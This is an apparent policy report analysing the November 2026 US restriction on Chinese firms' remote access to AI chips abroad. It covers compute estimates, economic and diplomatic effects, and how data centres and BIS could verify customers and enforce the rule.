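Supporters of equal treatment expect it to slow Chinese AI without unacceptable harm to the United States. The outcome depends mainly on how much computing power Chinese companies rent and how soon they could replace it. By early December 2026 the November rule had been in force for little more than two weeks, so most of the evidence is earlier estimates and statements from people with a stake in the outcome.

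### How much computing power China rents

The US government may not know how many chips Chinese companies rent. BIS was still mapping their rentals in August 2026, three months before it restricted them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Outside researchers work from press releases, earnings calls and news reports. They usually count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the combined peak speed of a mix of chips.

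King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between about 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is nearly everything that anyone could rent, so Chinese companies would have to outbid every other customer in the world to reach it. King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025, then removes sales to China and to firms that don't run clouds, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting the chips that leading American developers use leaves about 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers reduces this to 9 million.

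The lower figure comes from reported rentals, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. But the figure leaves out unreported deals, and it may include data centres that operators have announced but not finished. King published the figure in May, so it cannot include Tencent's October contract with Oracle for about 100,000 chips.

King's best-known claim is that renting could already be adding more than 60% to China's computing power. If Chinese companies rent 670,000 H100-equivalents, that percentage implies that China itself has fewer than 1.12 million:

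**670,000 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.12 million**

Other researchers think China has much more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, including smuggled chips. Rented chips would add about 37% to that total, using King's figure of 670,000. The claim of "over 60%" therefore depends as much on a low estimate of what China owns as on the estimate of what it rents.

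ChinaTalk's estimate for rentals is higher, at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria assigned a range of sizes to each known cluster and added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and added them up, 200,000 times in all. This method shows how much the assumptions could change the total, but not whether the multiplier is right.

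Both estimates also depend heavily on one customer, ByteDance. The cluster it has been building with Oracle in Southeast Asia is the largest source of uncertainty in ChinaTalk's calculation. If the cluster reached the 250,000 B300s that SemiAnalysis projected for the summer of 2026, it would provide about 570,000 H100-equivalents, or 85% of King's lower figure. A delay of a few months there could change the national estimate more than all the small rentals combined.

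### Rented, owned and smuggled chips

ChinaTalk puts the computing power available to Chinese companies at 2.8 million H100-equivalents: about 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling, 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers and the 1.03 million rented abroad. The unit doesn't reflect some differences in usefulness. For example, China bought roughly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

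Nick Corvino inferred China's total compute from demand in the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. He estimated that China's AI work needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that only 20% of the country's chips are in use at any moment, since many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total.

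This agreement offers limited reassurance because it depends on Corvino's figure of 20% of chips at work. At 30% the estimate falls to 1.9 million, and at 10% it rises to 5.6 million. Corvino's figure also describes chips that China has bought, while more than a third of Zakaria's total is rented, so the two methods may have reached the same number for different things.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers only smuggling. The research organisation estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One part of its method scales up the number of missing chips described in indictments and news reports, because investigators probably detect only about a quarter of the traffic. This gives 530,000. The other part multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles, which gives 700,000.

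Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote an earlier smuggling estimate for CNAS, forecasts that China will acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s, or roughly 730,000 H100s, during 2026. He treats rented chips separately.

| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent | 670,000 | Up to 9 million |
| ChinaTalk, rented | The same, with an allowance for undiscovered rentals | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
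| ChinaTalk, total | Imported, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Grunewald | Chips China acquires during 2026 | 730,000 | 340,000 to 1.4 million |

King's and Epoch's figures are nearly identical, but King's covers chips outside China that belong to someone else, while Epoch's covers chips inside China. Together they come to about 1.3 million. Adding Epoch's figure to ChinaTalk's total would double-count smuggled chips, because that total already includes 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Replacing those with Epoch's estimate raises the total to about 3 million.

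Grunewald's forecast covers one year's new chips, so adding it to the 1.8 million chips that ChinaTalk counted inside China gives about 2.5 million by the end of 2026. If Chinese companies rent another million, rented chips would make up about 28% of the total. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the share at 23% for 2026 and expects it could reach 32% in 2027, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

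These shares look lower than King's percentage partly because they use a different base. If 23% of China's computing power is rented, renting adds about 30% to the 77% that isn't.

Without restrictions, Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips could grow quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, reports a forecast that it will rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A strict rule could therefore mostly block computing power that Chinese companies don't have yet. That makes the rule easier to apply, since refusing a new contract is less disruptive than ending an old one.

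### What Chinese developers would lose

Chinese developers are short of computing power, so more of it would help them. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* says the shortage constrains China's whole AI industry and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as that industry combined.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The second model from now would then arrive after at least two years instead of one, though Moonshot could offset the delay by making each release a bigger step.

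This is what unnamed sources expect in the worst case. BIS can still approve large rentals, and small ones need no licence. It is also hard to tell whether the sources would gain more from stressing the damage, perhaps so that Beijing raises the matter in trade talks, or from playing it down to attract investors.

A simple calculation gives some idea of whether the expectation is plausible. If a model needs a fixed number of chip-hours and nothing else changes, losing a share *s* of a company's chips multiplies the time it needs:

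**new time = old time ÷ (1 − s)**

If a company lost 23% of its chips, IFP's estimate for the country as a whole, a six-month project would take nearly eight months. If it lost 36%, ChinaTalk's estimate, the project would take more than nine. The time would double only if the company lost half its chips. Moonshot may well rent that much, since a start-up has had less time and money than Tencent or Alibaba to build up its own stock. But Moonshot's expectation isn't a good guide to how much the rule would delay Chinese AI in general.

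The effect also depends on what the rented chips are used for. Garcia Herrero thinks China would mainly lose capacity for training. Distance seems unlikely to prevent Chinese companies from using overseas chips for large training runs, because the heavy data traffic stays inside the data centre and the developer in China only has to start the run, watch it and collect the model. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible, on the grounds that data takes too long to travel between China and the data centre. China's restrictions on sending private data abroad are a more serious obstacle than the delay.

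Corvino estimates that all Chinese training takes about 298 million H100-hours a year. The 1.03 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent could supply that in about 12 days. Either those companies use most of the rented chips for something else, such as serving customers outside China, or Corvino's estimate is far too low. A low estimate probably explains much of the gap, because he based it on DeepSeek-V3, a fairly small training run from 2024. If the companies also use many of the chips to serve foreign customers, a cut-off would hurt their foreign business more than their research.

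China might also have enough chips at home for its most important training runs. The 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents alone would be a large resource if engineers could connect them into big clusters, but they are scattered among many buyers, and Nvidia won't repair them. Rented clusters come ready to use and have newer chips, so losing them would probably set China back more than their share of the total suggests.

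The case of Z.AI, another Chinese developer, shows how hard it will be to measure the effect. The company missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' better defences against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The source thought the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI meanwhile released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three times as large. If that is right, the company has found a way to use less computing power, at least for one release.

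Other companies tried to rent chips abroad before Washington acted. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters story of 12 November based on three unnamed sources. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving overseas capacity, and some companies had already contacted data centres. The rule appeared four days later, so few of them can have signed and started large rentals in time. Their interest still suggests that they saw no equally good alternative at home.

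### Where the demand could go

Chinese companies that lose rented chips will look for others, and there are signs of what they would find.

ByteDance may already be using Huawei chips on a large scale. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 108,000 H100-equivalents, which ByteDance possibly owns and uses. Epoch expects the site to reach 341,000 in the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that a Huawei site in the same region will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 by early 2028. Together the two sites would add about 293,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the capacity ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent abroad.

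Chinese chips are also an expensive replacement. Epoch puts the capital cost of the Ulanqab site at $8.4 billion so far, or about $78,000 per H100-equivalent. Tom's Hardware reported in *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* that the cluster Aolani planned for ByteDance in Malaysia was worth around $2.5 billion, which works out to about $27,000 per H100-equivalent. The Malaysian figure may leave out the building and its power supply, so the real gap is probably smaller than threefold. ByteDance can afford the extra cost, but a start-up like Moonshot might not be able to.

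**Smuggling** has grown before when the US closed a legal route to chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 159,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. It attributes part of the increase to tighter export controls, which raised the incentive to smuggle. The Financial Times reported that after the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in about three months.

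The incentive to smuggle chips now looks very large. A server with Nvidia's B300 chips costs up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). If the server holds the usual eight chips, that is up to $425,000 per chip, nearly eight times what Datasection paid for the slightly older B200 in 2025. The price also shows that smuggled chips are scarce. Replacing a million rented H100-equivalents would take about two years of smuggling at the 2025 rate, in addition to what smugglers already bring in.

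For the United States, a smuggled chip is worse than a rented one, because nobody can cut it off or see who uses it. If strict controls led to even a quarter of the rented computing power being smuggled into China, that would offset some of the benefit. The risk is highest at data centres that bought chips for a Chinese tenant and can't find another tenant. An operator with loan payments due and thousands of idle chips is an obvious target for smugglers. BIS could reduce the risk by requiring operators that lose a Chinese tenant to report where their chips go.

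Chinese companies would find it easiest to move to data centres inside the United States, which the November rule doesn't cover. *China's Nvidia Loophole*, an older report by Gardizy, describes ByteDance renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use within the US, and the state-owned carrier China Telecom seeking a similar deal with other providers.

Asian data centres are trying to sell American customers the capacity they had meant for Chinese ones, Stan reports, citing Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing power. American companies could end up renting in Johor while Chinese companies rent in Virginia, and Chinese developers would then lose little except time and some money. This is the strongest practical reason to extend any restriction to chips in the United States. If those chips are left out, the forecasts of lost computing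 power are probably too high.

### Whether Chinese chipmakers would gain

Opponents often argue that tighter controls push China to build its own chips faster. ByteDance rents Nvidia chips because they are better and cheaper, and if it can't rent them, its money goes to Huawei. Huawei can use that money to improve its products, and more Chinese programmers will learn to write software for them.

In response to a similar argument about chip sales, the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that exports would add to China's supply but do little to slow its move to domestic chips. If access to American chips makes little difference to Beijing's plans, ending the rentals shouldn't speed them up much either.

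Chinese chipmakers are also held back more by technology and manufacturing capacity than by money. The Institute for Progress says Huawei doesn't plan to match Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest. It expects China's output of such chips to be only 1% to 2% of US production in 2026. Garcia Herrero says AI chip designers also compete with phone and car chipmakers for limited capacity at SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer. More orders from ByteDance would raise prices and lengthen waits before they produced many more chips.

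Garcia Herrero estimates that two current Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform 55% to 75% below the H100, so a buyer would need two to four of them to replace one H100. The gap depends on the measure, since ChinaTalk puts Huawei's older Ascend 910C at about three quarters of an H100's peak speed. By either measure, replacing a million H100-equivalents would take more chips than Huawei has made so far.

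Grunewald expects Chinese production to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028, as the memory maker CXMT produces more high-bandwidth memory. That would ease the shortage, so a cut-off would have most effect over the next two years. Someone who thinks the models of 2027 will be decisive has good reason to accept a stronger Huawei in 2030 in return. There is less reason to accept this if the contest will last decades, because a cut-off would guarantee Huawei the Chinese customers it would need to become a serious rival abroad.

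### Retaliation by Beijing

The Chinese government condemned the rule the day after BIS released it. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to the state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning applying its laws to business in other countries. Both ministries said the rule went against what the two governments had agreed. Neither said what the countermeasures would be.

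Beijing has carried out such threats before. In October 2025, shortly after BIS adopted the affiliates rule, China announced much wider export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, weapons and electronics. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures. China supplies most of the world's refined rare earths, and new mines and refineries take years to build, so American manufacturers would be vulnerable again.

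Garcia Herrero writes that the outcome depends on talks before the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. The suspension of the affiliates rule ends the same day, and operators with existing Chinese tenants need their licences about five weeks later. This timing means Washington could also offer to approve some of those licences in return for rare earths.

That possibility weakens the case for a flat ban more than the case for licensing. BIS can relax a case-by-case policy quietly, while lifting a ban would be a visible concession. But if officials use licences as leverage in trade talks, the computing power that Chinese companies get will depend on those talks and not on how dangerous their uses of it are. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) contrasts a transactional approach to China with robust enforcement of controls on chips and computing power, and considers a middle path more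 likely than either. If so, estimates that assume a complete cut-off overstate both the delay to Chinese AI and the risk of retaliation.

### The cost to American companies

Chinese customers matter a great deal to some American cloud providers. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) call Oracle's relationship with ByteDance the most underappreciated part of Oracle's growth and credit that relationship with making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the large American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, partly to serve Chinese customers.

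Nvidia and the large cloud companies have said much less about the November rule than governments have. Before the rule, Nvidia said it had no objection to ByteDance's plan with Aolani, which it considered consistent with the export controls then in force. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if the rule left overseas data centres without customers for their chips.

So far Nvidia seems to have plenty of other buyers. Stan cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that new orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. While that lasts, Nvidia can sell to others nearly all the chips that cloud providers would have bought to rent to Chinese companies. If demand for AI chips fell, the restriction would start to reduce Nvidia's sales. Oracle has a harder problem because it can't move a finished data centre out of Johor.

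The only market data since the rule comes from Liquid Compute's price index. Renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a fall of 7%. Jain links the fall to capacity that Asian operators had planned to rent to Chinese companies, and he expects prices to keep falling. His company would profit from finding new customers for that capacity, so he isn't neutral. On 24 November, the rule had been in force for only five days, and the price was still 58% higher than a year earlier. It would take several more months of data to separate the rule's effect from the market's ordinary volatility.

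If prices do fall because Chinese customers leave, other customers, such as an American start-up or a Japanese university, would pay less to rent the same chips. Their savings would offset part of the cost to the companies that own the chips.

### Operators, lenders and host countries

Much of the cost would fall outside the United States. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the data centre capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. Across all four countries, it could be as high as 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. These figures cover all kinds of data centre capacity, so they are a rough guide to who uses the AI chips.

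The owners stand to lose first. The two biggest operators with links to China, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the combined capacity of the region's ten largest operators. Both depend heavily on ByteDance, and because they aren't American, they can't use the exclusion from the five-country licence requirement. American private equity firms own four of the ten and were considering selling them. They would probably now get lower prices.

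Banks would be the next to bear losses, because Southeast Asian operators rely more on loans than the large American cloud companies do. Since 2023, data centres in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, which are shared among several banks. Southeast Asian banks provided 31% of this, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. Chinese banks are also exposed through their customers at home. Fifteen of them pledged $18.9 billion to a ByteDance loan that reportedly pays for data centres in Southeast Asia, so part of the loss would fall on China.

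Malaysia has the most to lose among the host countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centre and cloud investments came to 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026 alone, and that investors and lenders there are now reassessing the risks.

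The Malaysian government has mostly cooperated. Two days after the rule's release, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply. He also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The government then advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Singapore's Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). This advice goes further than the minister's statement, but it covers only those seven firms, not Chinese customers in general.

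On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected restrictions on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position is almost the reverse of the five-country requirement, which exempts American buyers. Although Malaysia can't change which chips need a US licence, it can decide how much to help American investigators, who will need local cooperation to find out who uses a data centre in Johor.

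Singapore's government has been more guarded. *US chip export control* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that two of its ministries said they were studying the details. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws. These statements commit Singapore to very little, but they give Chinese companies no reason to expect the government to defend their rentals.

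Host countries that resent the reach of US controls could buy Chinese systems instead. For now that threat isn't very credible, because Chinese manufacturers can't meet demand at home and an operator in Johor that wants American tenants needs Nvidia chips. It will become more credible if Chinese production grows as Grunewald expects. A Malaysian company that has waited two years for US licences, while a nearby American competitor needed none, would then have good reason to consider buying from Huawei.

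## How a data centre could know who uses its chips

Restricting Chinese companies' remote access to chips works only if somebody can tell which customers are Chinese. That is easy when Tencent signs the contract, but harder when a six-month-old software company in Singapore, with no website, asks to rent 1,000 B300 chips for a year from a data centre operator in Johor. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on what it knows about the customer, and US law defines knowledge more broadly than everyday English does.

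### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, a company knows a fact if it is certain of it or has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness if the company consciously disregards facts it has or wilfully avoids learning others. An operator that tells its sales staff never to ask where customers are headquartered is therefore in a worse position than one that asked and got a convincing lie.

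Carlson and Huneke's *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* traces the EAR's "high probability" wording to 1996. The US law against bribing foreign officials has used the same test since 1988, and its cases give some idea of how a court might apply it. In one case, the defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state and that privatisations there were especially risky. He also knew of press reports that his business partner had acted corruptly, and he had put shell companies between himself and that partner. Together, these facts were enough to show that he was aware of a high probability of bribery.

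No set percentage counts as a high probability. Garcia Herrero's estimate that more than 45% of Malaysia's data centre capacity has Chinese owners or tenants surely doesn't make every Malaysian order suspect. But a supplier that knows of this estimate, and whose customer refuses to name its parent company, would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

Carlson and Huneke advise an exporter that sees warning signs to investigate until it knows that no evasion will happen. This is stricter than the definition, under which a company is safe as long as it isn't aware of a high probability of evasion. Both advise companies on compliance for a living, so they have some reason to recommend more of it. A cautious operator might still follow their advice, because BIS decides which cases to bring.

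BIS can also add to companies' knowledge by publishing its findings. In May 2025, for example, it announced that certain Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend models, had probably involved violations of the EAR. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as conferring the agency's knowledge on industry. BIS could do the same for remote access by naming resellers it has found secretly serving Chinese companies.

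### What each company in the chain can see

An exporter of the most powerful chips is liable under the headquarters rule regardless of what it knew, but each company's liability under § 744.24 depends on its own knowledge. Companies in a supply chain have different information about how the chips are used.

| Company | What it normally knows | What it normally has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Which server builders and large clouds buy its chips | Where the finished servers go and who rents them |
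| Server builder | The buyer, the delivery address and the number of chips | Who the buyer's customers are |
| Host | The tenant, its electricity use and who enters the building | Who owns the tenant and who logs in to its servers |
| Operator | Who signs and pays, and how many chips each account uses | Who owns the customer and what its programs do |
| Reseller | Its own customers and what they pay | Whether a customer is acting for somebody else |

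Suppose the Singapore company is a reseller and sublets its 1,000 chips to a company in Shenzhen without telling the operator. The reseller knows the most but ships nothing, so BIS would have to argue that giving the Shenzhen company access amounts to transferring the chips. The operator may have done nothing wrong. If its support engineers then start getting requests from the Shenzhen company's staff, the operator can no longer ignore the question of who is using the chips, although the server builder still knows nothing.

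Companies can pass some of this information along by contract. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggests that buyers promise to comply with the EAR and impose the same duty on their customers. A server builder could also require the operator to report any new Chinese tenant before ordering more chips.

Under BIS's general advice on knowing your customer, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an exporter first looks for red flags. If it sees none, it can usually rely on what its customer says. The November 2026 rule goes further, requiring data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers.

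### Checking one customer

The 2025 guidance could form the basis of a thorough check. BIS wrote it to address smuggling and military and weapons uses, when ordinary commercial rentals to Chinese companies were still lawful. It listed as a red flag a cloud provider that could not affirm that its users were headquartered outside China. An operator can now use the same questions to help decide whether it needs a licence.

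The operator in Johor would begin with the Singapore company's **identity**. BIS suggests getting its full name, address, line of business and, for a new customer, a copy of its business licence. It advises particular care with companies founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began, and with addresses that belong to law firms or virtual offices. A recent founding date is weak evidence by itself, since most AI start-ups are young.

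The next step is to trace the customer's **beneficial owners** through any holding companies, identify its **ultimate parent** and find where that parent is headquartered. BIS treats it as a red flag if the customer refuses to disclose this information or the exporter cannot find it.

**Location** doesn't reliably show which company a user works for. Somebody logging in from Shenzhen may work for a French company, whose rentals § 744.24 doesn't cover, and a Chinese company's engineer may log in from Singapore. Network addresses can also give a false location. They are useful mainly for deciding which customers to question further.

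The customer's **intended use** and the **volume** it wants should fit what the operator knows about its business. At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour, 1,000 B300s cost:

**1,000 × $7.19 × 8,760 hours ≈ $63 million a year**

If the Singapore company has annual sales of $2 million, somebody else is probably paying, and the operator should find out who. The operator also has to ask what the chips are used for, because recommender systems are exempt.

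BIS suggests asking for signed statements on several of these points. Greenberg Traurig recommends that customers renew theirs periodically, and that data centres check customers' press statements for anything that contradicts them. If the Singapore company said it would use the chips to recommend shoes, and a Shenzhen company then thanks it for help in training a language model, the operator has reason to question the customer. A signed statement proves little about who the customer is, because a dishonest customer will sign a false one. But it makes a lie easier to prove later, and it can give the operator grounds to end the contract.

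**Monitoring** continues after the customer gets its account, because a customer's owners can change and its contract can grow. The operator should repeat the relevant checks when the customer asks for more chips or a different company starts paying. It also needs **records** of what it asked and what it was told, since the outcome of a later dispute would depend on what it knew at the time. The EAR's standard retention period is five years. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, expects that cloud providers will need to document individual transactions if the bill becomes law.

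Chip suppliers have to check the data centre as well. BIS recommends visiting it or hiring an independent auditor, and getting written confirmation that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers. A data centre that cannot run the chips it has ordered may be planning to send them elsewhere.

BIS also advised extra scrutiny of data centres that can run at least 10 megawatts of AI servers. That is enough power for about 14,000 H100s at 700 watts each, if nothing else used electricity. But 758 H100s, enough to exceed the licensing threshold in the November 2026 rule, draw only about half a megawatt. A supplier that still uses the 10-megawatt figure to decide which data centres to investigate would miss many that may now need a licence.

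### How banks do it

Banks have carried out similar checks for decades to prevent money laundering. An American bank generally has to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company opening an account, and a person who controls the company. The bank then watches the account and reports suspicious payments to the government.

A bank uses ownership documents to identify the people who own a company, but an operator applying the chip rule needs the same documents to show where the top company has its headquarters. A listed company in Shenzhen with thousands of small shareholders may have no individual owner above 25%, yet it is plainly Chinese under the chip rule. If a Chinese founder has moved his company to Singapore, the bank's check would identify him but would not establish where the company is run from.

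Banks can also see more of the information they need than data centre operators can. A bank's records show the amount, sender and recipient of each payment. An operator's records show that a customer used 1,000 chips all night, but not whose model the chips were training.

Banks and cloud operators both have trouble detecting customers who split their business among several providers. A person who divides a large sum among five banks may look harmless to each bank, and a company that rents 500 H100s from each of two operators may look harmless to both. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its report *Partnering in the Fight Against Financial Crime* (2022) is about sharing information between private institutions and how this conflicts with data protection. Cloud operators would face the same conflict if BIS wanted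 them to compare customers, and they have no equivalent of the FATF to set common standards.

### The proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies that provide Infrastructure as a Service to carry out know-your-customer checks like those used by banks, according to Fenwick's *Latest Updates in Trade Controls for the Tech Sector*. The companies would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or substantially controlled it. They would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

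The law firm Benesch warned that providers might have to change their relationships with foreign resellers. Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* notes that the proposal included some restrictions as well as the checks and reports.

The proposal responded to concern about foreign hackers renting American servers, so it covered foreign customers in general. It would have applied to a data centre in Virginia, where § 744.24 has no effect, but not to foreign operators such as Indosat or Datasection. Cloud companies objected that the checks would be expensive, could conflict with foreign privacy laws and would send customers to foreign competitors. Many also doubted that the checks would do much to hinder hackers who already used stolen identities.

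The Commerce Department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order on which its reporting requirement for AI training was based. The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 would revive the idea of verifying users' identities.

Researchers had suggested checking fewer customers. Heim and Egan's 2023 design applied only to the few customers with enough computing power to train a frontier model. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim and other researchers, proposed that providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and help enforce the rules. Keeping records is the easiest of these for a company that already bills by the hour. Verification is harder because the provider may have no evidence beyond the customer's own account of its work.

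### The list of remote users for H200s

Since January 2026, BIS has had a more direct way to learn about remote users, because exporters that seek case-by-case review of H200-class shipments to China have to list certain remote users. According to the Federal Register, the exporter gets the names from the buyer or anyone else in the transaction who knows them.

BIS therefore receives a Chinese cloud company's description of its own customers through an American seller that may have no independent way to confirm it. BIS has said it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of parts of what exporters certify, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but it did not say how it would confirm who logs in to a server in Beijing.

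The BIS rule requires an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial interest in the exporter or the buyer, to test samples from every shipment of chips. It does not require a similar outside check of the list of users, even though a false list would be harder to detect than a chip that is faster than advertised. BIS could correct this in licences under § 744.24 by making operators pay an independent auditor to compare the customer list with billing records and share registers.

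### Usage records and patterns of work

Operators already record how many chips each account uses and for how long, which is the most useful technical evidence. Multiplying the number of chips by the time used and the chips' speed gives an upper limit on how much training the customer could have done. BIS could ask for these figures every month without seeing any of the customer's data.

Patterns of use can also suggest what kind of work the chips are doing. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate for a moment and exchange results, day and night for weeks. Chips that answer users' questions are usually busier when those users are awake, and they exchange less data between servers. An operator can see some of this from electricity use and network traffic, even if the customer's programs and files are encrypted.

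Software that classifies customers' work by its pattern of chip use can miss training, because reinforcement learning makes training look more like everyday use and a customer can alter the pattern to hide its work. The software will also flag innocent customers. Suppose an operator has 1,000 customers who have promised not to train models, and 10 of them are breaking the promise. If the software flags 90% of the offenders and 5% of the others, it will flag 9 offenders and about 50 honest customers. The operator could reasonably question all of them, but it should not cut them off on this evidence.

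Even an operator that could classify every workload perfectly would not know who the work is for. A Malaysian bank and a company in Shenzhen could train the same model on the same number of chips and would use electricity identically. Classification is therefore most useful after the operator has identified the customer, for example to check that chips exempted for running a recommender system are not training a language model.

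### Checking where a chip is

Location checks use the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted computer sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer correctly, because it requires a secret key stored inside the chip. The computer then measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

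**maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

If a computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in Johor after 4 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The method can't prove that a chip is far away, since a slow reply may just mean a slow network. It also depends on the key staying secret.

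Such checks would help against smuggling. An inspector sees the servers in a warehouse only on the day of the visit, but a chip could report its location every hour. If 2,000 chips in Johor stopped replying in the same week, BIS would know to ask the operator about them long before the next inspection. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act, one of the bills in the negotiated defence bill, would require location verification for exported chips.

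A location check doesn't reveal who is using a chip. INF Tech's 2,304 chips were in Jakarta, where Indosat said they were, so they would have passed every check while a company in Shanghai used them. The chip's reply comes from Jakarta wherever the user logs in from. Checking the user's network address as well wouldn't solve the problem, because the rule depends on where a company is headquartered, not where its engineers are.

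Location checks could still indirectly support a rule on remote access by making it harder for operators that lose Chinese tenants to sell their idle chips to smugglers without BIS noticing.

### Whether BIS could enforce the rule

BIS relies on companies to do most of this work because it has few staff, and enforcing the hardware rules already stretches them. CNAS researchers reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. It may have added others since, but Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects, and one officer visiting two a week would need more than a year to see them all.

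Officers would also learn less from such a visit than they do in a smuggling case. They can count the servers and compare them with the shipping papers, but to find out who rents the servers they need the operator's contracts, billing records and customer files, as well as the cooperation of the operator and probably of the host government.

Licence applications add to officials' workload in Washington. BIS expected its H200 policy to bring in 100 more applications a year, and estimates that an applicant needs 29.7 minutes to complete one. That may be about right for filling in the form, but it can hardly include tracing the owners of every remote user. The officials who review the application also have to understand who those owners are, and BIS does not estimate how long their review takes.

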